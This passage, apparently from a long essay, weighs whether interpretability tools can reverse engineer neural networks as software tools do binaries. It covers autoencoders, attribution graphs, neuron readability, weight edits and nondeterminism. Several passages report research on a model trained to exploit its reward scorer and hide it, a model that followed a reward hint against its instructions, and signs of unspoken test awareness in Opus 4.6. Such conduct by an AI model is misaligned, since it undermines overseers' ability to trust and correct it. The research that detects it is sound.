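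Much of Claude's arithmetic was right. For instance, it worked out from stored averages that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But it mostly studied the first and last layers and filled in the meaning from collections it knew. Ahmed ran most tests only once, used a different model from the one Takehi and colleagues used, and notes that tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. The tests therefore cast doubt on one explanation for correct answers, but they do not show that Astra's correct answers were lucky guesses.

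The two studies also differed in how much they told the model. For the games, Astra's instructions identified the inputs that represented the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles. Ahmed said only that the inputs were red, green and blue. Astra therefore started with the kind of information that Yona thought reverse engineers needed most. Astra failed to identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It succeeded once it could see which tokens the attention heads attended to as the models ran.

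An edit to a network is easier to check than a reading of it, because anyone can run the edited network. According to Ahmed, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Ahmed points out that a successful edit may come from searching rather than understanding, so it doesn't prove that the editor's explanation of the network is right.

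Ahmed's tests also withheld the network's task, which the other researchers always knew. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network added numbers, and could check their explanation on every possible sum. Huang and colleagues chose tasks for which they could often guess the program in advance. Someone who knows the task can look for ways of doing it, and has a good chance of recognising one. A language model does so many things that a researcher first has to decide which of them to explain.

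## What the tools show inside large language models

Researchers can inspect the activations of a large language model just as they can those of a small network, but each step of the computation produces a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers. The main tools split this list into features, trace features through the model to a particular answer, or describe the list in words.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

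The simplest method would be to name the neurons one at a time, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some neurons correspond to a single recognisable feature, although this seemed rare in large language models.

The paper's explanation was superposition. Suppose a model has only two neurons but needs three features, for French, cooking and football. It could give each feature its own combination of activations:

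| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can recognise cooking from the combination of −0.5 and 0.87, although neither neuron stands for cooking alone. The scheme is less reliable when features occur together. For example, cooking and football add up to −1 and 0, the exact opposite of French. Such mix-ups do little harm if they are rare, and most features are absent from most texts. A layer with thousands of neurons instead of two has room for a very large number of directions that hardly interfere with one another.

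A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to undo this packing. It takes in the activations from one point in the model and produces a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then approximates the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training rewards a close match and penalises the use of many features at once.

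Without the penalty, even the small example would have more than one answer. The activations 1 and 0 could mean French at strength 1, or French at strength 2 with cooking and football at strength 1 each, because 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 0.87 − 0.87 = 0. The penalty favours the first reading, which is correct only if the model uses few features at a time.

People, or other language models, then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Features found with early autoencoders included ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers usually check an autoencoder by measuring how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces. They also check whether the names predict where a feature will be active, whether single features match known concepts, and whether changing a feature changes the model's output as intended.

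### Do good scores mean the right features?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested these checks on artificial data whose true features were known. They made up 3,200 feature directions and combined about 20 at a time to generate artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers. Some features occurred far more often than others, as they do in real text. Four leading types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

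The contrast was even sharper in an easier version where every feature was equally common. The fourth type recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while another found 3 of them and still reproduced about two thirds of the variation.

The researchers then turned to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Nobody knows its true features, so they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which an essential part stayed at or near its random starting values:

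| Check | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Names predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Edits work as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the partly random versions could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees, so it may have learned something real. But if an autoencoder can score this well with most of its freedom removed, a good score is weak evidence that its features are the ones the model uses.

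Another approach is to test whether the features are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They compared this with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe is trained on labelled examples and does not identify features.

The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different sources for a harder test. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get the model to ignore its rules. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to, for instance, repeat it in capital letters. The researchers expected features to do well on the harder test, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

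Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the harder test, scoring 0.999, where 1 means that it rates every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the harder test. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information, since a linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals.

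*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, compared the two approaches on many datasets. Sparse autoencoders occasionally did better on an individual dataset but had no consistent advantage.

Smith and colleagues did find one use for the features, which was to expose flaws in the data. One of the best features at telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed such giveaways from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. They also pointed out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. The results are a good reason to use a probe when people know what they want to detect, but they matter less when people don't yet know what to look for, as with the question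 marks.

### Tracing one answer

A list of features is like a list of a program's variables, without the instructions that connect them. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding the connections behind a single answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build what they call an attribution graph:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons with features instead. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
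2. They run one prompt through the model and record the active features. Wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, they add a correction, called an error node. They also copy the model's attention, meaning how much it read from each earlier token. The result reproduces the model's output for this prompt exactly.
3. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its strength multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards "say Austin", it contributes 2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections.
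4. A program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. People name the remaining features and group similar ones together.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. In one example, Haiku correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

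In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group the researchers named "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both led to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so Haiku seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from Haiku's own. The researchers therefore intervened in Haiku itself. To suppress a group of features, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength:

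| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens and "say a capital" hardly changes; Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a second prompt, which asked about Oakland. This swap is the most convincing of the tests, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. It resembles changing eax from 20 to 60 in a debugger to see what the program does next. But the debugger's user knows that eax holds the price, while Lindsey and colleagues had to decide which features made up "Texas" and how strongly to intervene. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

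Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, using their own judgement of what counts as insight. They say that the published examples are successes and that each covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

Ameisen and colleagues compared the transcoder's version of an 18-layer test model with the original, using prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Without the corrections, the transcoder's version chose the same next token half the time. With the corrections, it always matches the original on the prompt in question, but may compute the result differently.

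To compare the routes, the researchers made the same changes in both versions. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The tests of individual graphs were more lenient, because the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and reported the one with the strongest effect.

Some graphs miss the interesting part. When Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from three options, the graph for its answer, "B", showed information coming from the correct option, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method copies without explaining. In another case, someone had disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly everything active on those words was an error node, so the researchers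 could not trace why Haiku refused.

Arithmetic allowed a more thorough check, because the researchers could record every feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Haiku estimated the size of the answer along one route and found its last digit along another. A feature for the last digits 6 and 9 made answers ending in 5 more likely, while others made answers around 92 more likely, and together they gave 95.

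When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91.

The researchers also mislabelled some of these features at first, when they had seen them only in ordinary text. For instance, they thought the feature for 6 + 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by looking at the full table of sums, but no such table exists for a feature that concerns, say, refusing a request.

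### Several explanations of one model

Different transcoders can also produce different graphs for the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model a shortened form of the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, one path in the graph ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder merged all seven into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a step in the longer one, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the model itself performs that step, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

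The features found also depend on the size of the transcoder. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. They found many features for saying "during", each limited to certain contexts. Larger transcoders divided these features more finely, and no particular size is obviously correct.

Retraining an autoencoder can also change the features it finds. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found autoencoders highly sensitive to their settings and random starting values. In their own artificial test, two types of autoencoder reproduced the activations equally well, although one recovered about five times as many of the true features as the other.

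A decompiler also has many possible outputs for one binary, but if they all compile to the same bytes, they differ only in things like names and layout. Explanations of a language model can differ about the steps of the computation, though sometimes they disagree less than they seem to. Other researchers have described language models as adding by representing numbers on circles, much like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Ameisen and colleagues think that their features for rough size and last digit are largely the same method in another form, though some features, such as those for sums that begin with 95, do not fit the circles. To decide between two explanations that really conflict, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

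### Describing activations in words

In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that does not use a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The first takes the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second produces an estimate of the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both copies when the estimate is accurate.

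This reward doesn't require readable text, and some early attempts ended in gibberish that still carried the information. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. This scored 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means rebuilding them perfectly. Full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only a little, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

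The method resembles recompiling a decompiled program to see whether it produces the same bytes, though the match is much looser. Both methods are weak on details that the test barely covers. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text named a specific source that the passage never mentions. Such false statements were common, and training did not make them rarer. Deleting a true statement usually made the rebuilt activations less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was not reliable enough to check individual statements. The researchers put more trust in general themes and in statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

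Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool's text by editing it. They repeated an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues had given Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". In the original experiment, features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the tool's text at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activations from both texts and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, this produced a line that ended with the new rhyme.

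The edit might just have made mouse-related words more likely, but another experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the tool's text, leaving the parts about numbers unchanged, the model gave odd answers more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the publicly available version of the model.

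The most useful result came from investigating a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's text referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. They found some, which gave this explanation the independent evidence that most explanations of a language model lack.

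The researchers also ran an audit with a known answer. An earlier team had trained a version of Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its replies, and to hide this. AI agents had to discover the cause of the model's behavior. Agents with the new tool could do so even without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

The result depended on which layer the researchers examined. A version of the tool trained on a later layer did not reveal the cause. Some of the information may also have come from the tool itself, which began as a copy of the model under audit and so shared its knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle infer things that the activations do not contain.

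This doubt matters most when nobody can check the answer. The researchers used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of the transcripts showed such signs, and on seven of those sets the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also showed them, and both were about designing tests. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the share. The tool therefore seems to respond to something relevant, but its percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

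It also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. The Jacobian lens, a tool from the same company, takes less because it converts activations into a list of related words with a single calculation per layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported preliminary results for an improved version in October.

### Are neurons the right units after all?

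Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to read. *Zoom In*, which Nick Cammarata helped write, introduced that idea with an example from the image classifier InceptionV1. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the idea, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the main evidence for it.

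That evidence had seemed strong. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. *Zoom In* described a car feature that was spread across several dog-detecting neurons in the next layer, apparently to store it. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

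Cammarata now blames InceptionV1's design for the neurons that combine unrelated things. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, it should have remained, since the network was no larger. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not combine unrelated things.

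Storing the car feature in the dog neurons would require later neurons to read it back out, and Cammarata found none that did. Cammarata also does not know of any other published circuit of this kind.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network has two neurons and only two features, but each feature activates both neurons in a different proportion. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to neurons that expand to detect related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

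Cammarata reports preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job if researchers ignore the weaker responses and several related jobs if they include them. Cammarata calls the 90% a rough pointer. Among the poles that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but this figure counts only strong activations and comes from small samples.

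A high threshold could also hide evidence for superposition. In the example with two neurons, French activates the first neuron at 1, while cooking and football change its activation by only half as much. A researcher who looked only at its strongest activations would conclude that it was a neuron for French.

It therefore matters whether the model uses its weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire co-authored by Cammarata, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Weak activations thus matter little on average, though the average can hide larger effects on unusual tasks.

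The researchers also had AI agents describe neurons in words and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since "mentions Colorado" would rule out most random passages. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers replaced a neuron with these predictions, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

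These results suggest that neurons are far more readable than most researchers had assumed, but they don't show that neurons are the best units. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier compared transcoder features with neurons whose weak activations they had removed, and the features did substantially better on every measure, including interpretability. That comparison used other models and an automatic score, so it doesn't settle which units are best either.

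The dispute also concerns only part of a language model. The autoencoders in the studies by Korznikov, Smith and their colleagues read the shared running total, not the neurons. That total could hold features in superposition even if every neuron represented a single feature. A concept such as harmful intent might also involve many neurons, each interpretable on its own.

If Goodfire is right, however, researchers can do without the second network and avoid its errors. Neurons would then be meaningful units built into the architecture, like byte-sized memory locations in a program, and the main task would be to work out how they act together.

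### Patching a language model

Programmers can sometimes repair a program without its source code by patching it, which means changing a few bytes of the binary. In the shop's function, the instruction 83 F8 32 compares the order with 50. Changing the 32 to 64 raises the limit for free delivery to 100, and anyone with the processor's manual can work out the effect on every possible order.

GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which greatly improved the small model's mathematics score, looks similar. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* shows the changes in layers 15 and 19, where Astra subtracted one direction from the output weights of 64 neurons. The original model often checked its work repeatedly and hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens in 93.0% of runs, compared with 33.1% after the edit. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from finishing answers rather than from better mathematics.

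*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how Astra found the direction. Astra's instructions had mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra read some of the model's answers, wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction in the activations that separated the two. It then changed the weights to push against that direction. Wang and colleagues show that this amounts to steering, an existing technique in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Astra found the fault by experiment, as a programmer with a debugger would, rather than by reading the weights.

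Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edit with ordinary training. Syed let gradient descent adjust only the weights with the steepest slopes, using correct answers that the model itself had given to other problems. Fifty examples and a few minutes on one graphics processor were enough for a large improvement, while adjusting randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. These edits were concentrated in the first three layers, far from Astra's. The table gives the share of problems that the model finished and got right within about 32,000 tokens:

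| Version of the model | Finished and correct |
|---|---|
| Astra's edit, as reproduced by Syed | 52.1% |
| Syed's edits at full strength | 45.6–45.7% |
| Syed's largest edit at half strength | 46.7% |
| Astra's edit plus Syed's at half strength | 62.2% |

With limits of up to 16,000 tokens, Syed's edits did better than Astra's. At about 4,000 tokens the difference was 39.5% to 6.7%.

Two edits in different places each reduced the same fault, and together they reduced it more than either did alone. Syed could match one of the smaller edits without changing any weights, by adding three fixed lists of numbers to the activations. A successful patch to a network therefore doesn't show that the weights it changed had caused the fault.

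## Which conditions made the software tools possible, and which of them networks meet

A programmer who changes a byte in the shop's binary can look up what the new instruction does. Astra and Syed could also calculate the effect of their edits on any given prompt, because a network's arithmetic follows exact rules. But they could not look up in any manual what the weights they changed were for. Premise 3 of the forecast, that networks are like programs, is therefore only partly true. How much the differences matter depends on which conditions the software tools needed and which only helped.

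### Exact rules and full access

Every tool that works on binaries depends on the processor's rules. Gill's checking routines had to carry out each order exactly as the EDSAC would, and a decompiler can turn the bytes 7F 03 into an "if" only because a manual defines them as a conditional jump. In a network, the rules are multiplication, addition and simple functions such as the cut-off at zero. Researchers chose these operations when they designed the architecture, and they know them as exactly as programmers know a processor's instructions.

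Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing machines at three levels. Applied to the shop, the levels look like this:

| Level | The shop's program | The shop's network |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation: what the parts do | 83 C0 05 adds 5 to eax | Seven weights turn 20 into 41 and 17, and then into 25 |
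| Algorithm: what the values stand for, and the steps | Take the price and add the charge | (2 × price + 1) − (price − 3) + 1, which comes to price + 5 |
| Goal: what the computation is for | Charge for delivery | Charge for delivery |

Researchers know essentially everything about how a network is implemented, but for a large network they have to discover the algorithm. The processor's manual doesn't explain why the shop adds 5 either, but the programmer had decided that the number in eax was a price, whereas nobody decided what 41 and 17 stand for.

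Debuggers also needed access to memory and registers. Researchers can get this kind of access more easily in networks than in most machines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can measure a network exactly and change any part of it at any moment. Reading an activation doesn't disturb the network, whereas Thompson and Layzell sometimes stopped their evolved circuit just by measuring it. But only people who have the weights have this access. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet sees only text, just as the user of a website can't disassemble the program on its server.

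### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Debuggers benefited most from determinism, because a programmer who looks for an error by rerunning a program needs it to behave the same way each time. Record-and-replay tools restore determinism for programs that lack it. Profilers need it less because they can average over many runs.

People who send a language model the same prompt twice often get two different answers, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi call experiments on networks perfectly reproducible. The variation is partly deliberate, because the model gives every possible next token a probability and the software around it usually picks one at random. Programmers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the answers may still vary.

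Many people blamed graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was not the main cause. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation, which is that the load on the server varies. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) puts the distinction, a model's calculation can be deterministic for a given batch of requests and still depend on which batch a request lands in. It happens like this:

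1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together. The size of this batch depends on how many people are using the model at that moment.
2. The routines that add up long lists of numbers split each list into pieces and add up the pieces in parallel. They may split the same list differently when the batch size changes.
3. Computers round their results, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.
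4. Real processors keep more digits, so the scores of the possible next tokens change only slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can be enough to put the other one first.
5. The model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer can be completely different.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured how batching affects the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by running 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, they hardly ever agreed for more than a few tokens in a row.

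*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends keeping more digits in parts of the calculation, which makes such differences rarer but may not eliminate them. Thinking Machines removed them completely by writing routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers before the change, and all 1,000 matched afterwards. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

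The fixed order is slower because it gives up some of the shortcuts that make large batches efficient. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang served 11 requests at 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, their combined speed fell to 415. Gond and colleagues therefore generate tokens the fast way, recheck them in groups of a fixed size, and redo any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) also gets repeatable answers by changing how the server schedules requests, on the grounds that fixing the order for every batch size is stricter than necessary.

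*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, and these results support that. The problem is small for interpretability, because researchers usually run their own copy of a model and can keep the batch the same. Runs of an agent that searches the web are harder to repeat, since the pages may change, but researchers can record what the agent received, as rr does for system calls.

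### What would count as a bug

To find a fault with a debugger, the user has to know what the program should have done, but a decompiler's user can find out how a program works without such a specification.

Networks do have one exact standard, the loss that training reduces. It is a poor specification, because a language model that predicted its training text perfectly would also reproduce the mistakes and lies in that text. AI companies therefore publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These documents help people judge a model's replies, but they use words such as "honest" and "harmful", which are not precise enough to settle in every case whether a reply is a bug. If a model bluntly tells a patient that a treatment seldom works, for example, two careful readers may disagree about whether it has followed the document.

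A project from October 2026 shows how exact a specification for software can be. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

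EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They are possible only because the processor's instructions have exact semantics.

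The specification "never crashes" is precise but narrow. It applies to almost any program, so nobody has to state what a library is for. The shop's three lines of code would satisfy it on a price of 60 even if they charged for delivery, which the owner wants to be free above 50.

A network meets the same specification almost automatically, because its multiplications and additions always finish and produce an output, even if that output is false or harmful. Researchers can state some stricter properties exactly, such as that a slight change to one pixel never changes an image classifier's answer. But nobody has an equally exact definition of a false or harmful reply, so there is no exact statement about such replies to prove.

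People can still recognise some faults without a formal specification, as they did when Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. The lack of a specification is a bigger problem for faults that have not appeared yet, because a tool can't search for them automatically without a definition.

### Compilers, parts and authors

Debuggers became much easier to use once compilers recorded names and line numbers, but people could understand programs without these records. The teams that read the Morris worm had almost none, and decompilers are designed for programs that lack them.

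The software that trains networks can also help, though it provides less. It can save copies of the network during training, which let Nanda and colleagues find out when their network's trigonometric method had formed. It can keep the training examples, which showed why Opus 4.6 changed languages. It can also make the network simpler, as Gao and colleagues did by forcing most weights to zero. But it can't record what a neuron stands for, because that information appears nowhere in the training procedure.

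Any explanation of a program depended on its parts having separate meanings. A reader of the shop's program can understand the line that adds the delivery charge without thinking about the line that prints the total. Programs meet this condition imperfectly, since a variable called "total" may hold something else after years of changes, but they meet it well enough for people to read one function at a time.

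It is much less certain that networks meet this condition. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that methods for finding circuits assume each of the smallest parts does only one thing.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, add that many studies find the parts a behaviour depends on but don't work out what those parts do. They cite research on GPT models in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not mean that changing those layers would edit the fact effectively. Neuroscientists were similarly disappointed by large projects to map the brain's connections. They had hoped the map would reveal how the brain produces its abilities, but parts of the brain rarely correspond one to one with the functions that theories describe.

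Cammarata's preliminary figures suggest that this comparison is too pessimistic about networks, but neurons whose individual functions are clear may still combine in ways nobody can follow.

Experts also read binaries faster because they can guess what a programmer would have written. They can manage without such guesses, since malware analysts regularly read programs whose authors try to mislead them. A network has no author, but people wrote the text it learned from, which may be why researchers find features for Texas and for planned rhymes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks also rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. Nanda's network is an intermediate case, because its formulas are in school textbooks but few people would think of using them to add whole numbers.

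### Testing an explanation

Hobbyists who decompile a game by matching its bytes have a test that tells them for certain when a function is correct. Debuggers and Hex-Rays became useful without such a test, so it was not necessary. But the lack of one hurt profilers, and coding agents can work much faster when they have one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for explanations of networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if it also predicts the activations at each layer. For prices from 3 upwards, "add 5" matches all the outputs of the shop's network but doesn't predict the activations 41 and 17. "Double the price and add 1, then subtract the price less 3, then add 1" predicts both the outputs and the activations.

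This second explanation also does little more than restate the weights. An explanation can therefore easily get a perfect score for explanatory faithfulness by repeating the network's own arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are also short and help people understand. They concede that shortness isn't enough, since a compressed file is shorter than the original and usually harder to read. A network's arithmetic explains almost nothing without names, while a decompiled function is still readable C even if it lacks good ones.

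| Condition | Did the software tools need it? | Do networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designed semantics | Yes | Yes for the arithmetic, no for what the parts mean |
| A specification | Yes for finding faults, no for decompiling | Only for simple tasks and a few narrow properties |
| Determinism | It helped, especially with debugging | Yes, though it slows down shared servers |
| Full access to internal state | Yes | Yes, for people who have the weights |
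| Compilers that cooperate | It helped | Partly; training can save copies and data but has no names to save |
| Parts with separate meanings | Yes, for any explanation | Partly, and researchers disagree about how far |
| Authors who think as readers do | It helped | No author, though many features match human concepts |
| An exact test of success | It helped | Yes for outputs, no for whether an explanation is any good |

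Networks thus have the exact rules and the access that made the software tools possible. The main doubt is whether they have parts with separate meanings, and some researchers have argued about this on principle, without waiting for better tools.

### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), the cognitive scientists Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij criticise colleagues who want to reverse engineer the mind. They argue that "reverse engineering" covers two incompatible activities, and that neither works on something nobody engineered.

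Their example of copying a substance is porcelain. Europeans bought it from China for centuries before an alchemist in Saxony made true porcelain in 1708. Such a copy can be checked by comparing its properties, such as whiteness and translucency, with those of the original. The more properties match, the more likely the copy is the same substance.

Their other example is IBM's System/360 computer, which the Soviet Union invited its allies to help copy in 1967. The first copy appeared in 1971. The copies had to run IBM's programs but could be quite different inside. One model, the ES-1040, combined features that no single IBM model had. A successful copy therefore doesn't need similar parts, just as a laptop and a tiny Raspberry Pi computer can play the same film. Similar parts are also poor evidence of a successful copy, because two identical laptops can be doing unrelated things.

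Guest and colleagues conclude that people who believe the brain computes should not judge a model of the brain by how closely the model's activity correlates with brain activity. The warning is sound for interpretability too. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen but had no direct part in setting it.

Their broader argument is that reverse engineering depends on hints. The engineers who built the Soviet copies knew how computers work in general and could assume that IBM had built its machines from separate modules. They also had documents, such as those the Poles had on input and output and those the East Germans had on the chips. Without such help, Guest and colleagues argue, there are far too many possible designs to search. Nobody designed the brain, so no such documents exist for it, and by their argument nobody can reverse engineer it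 in the proper sense.

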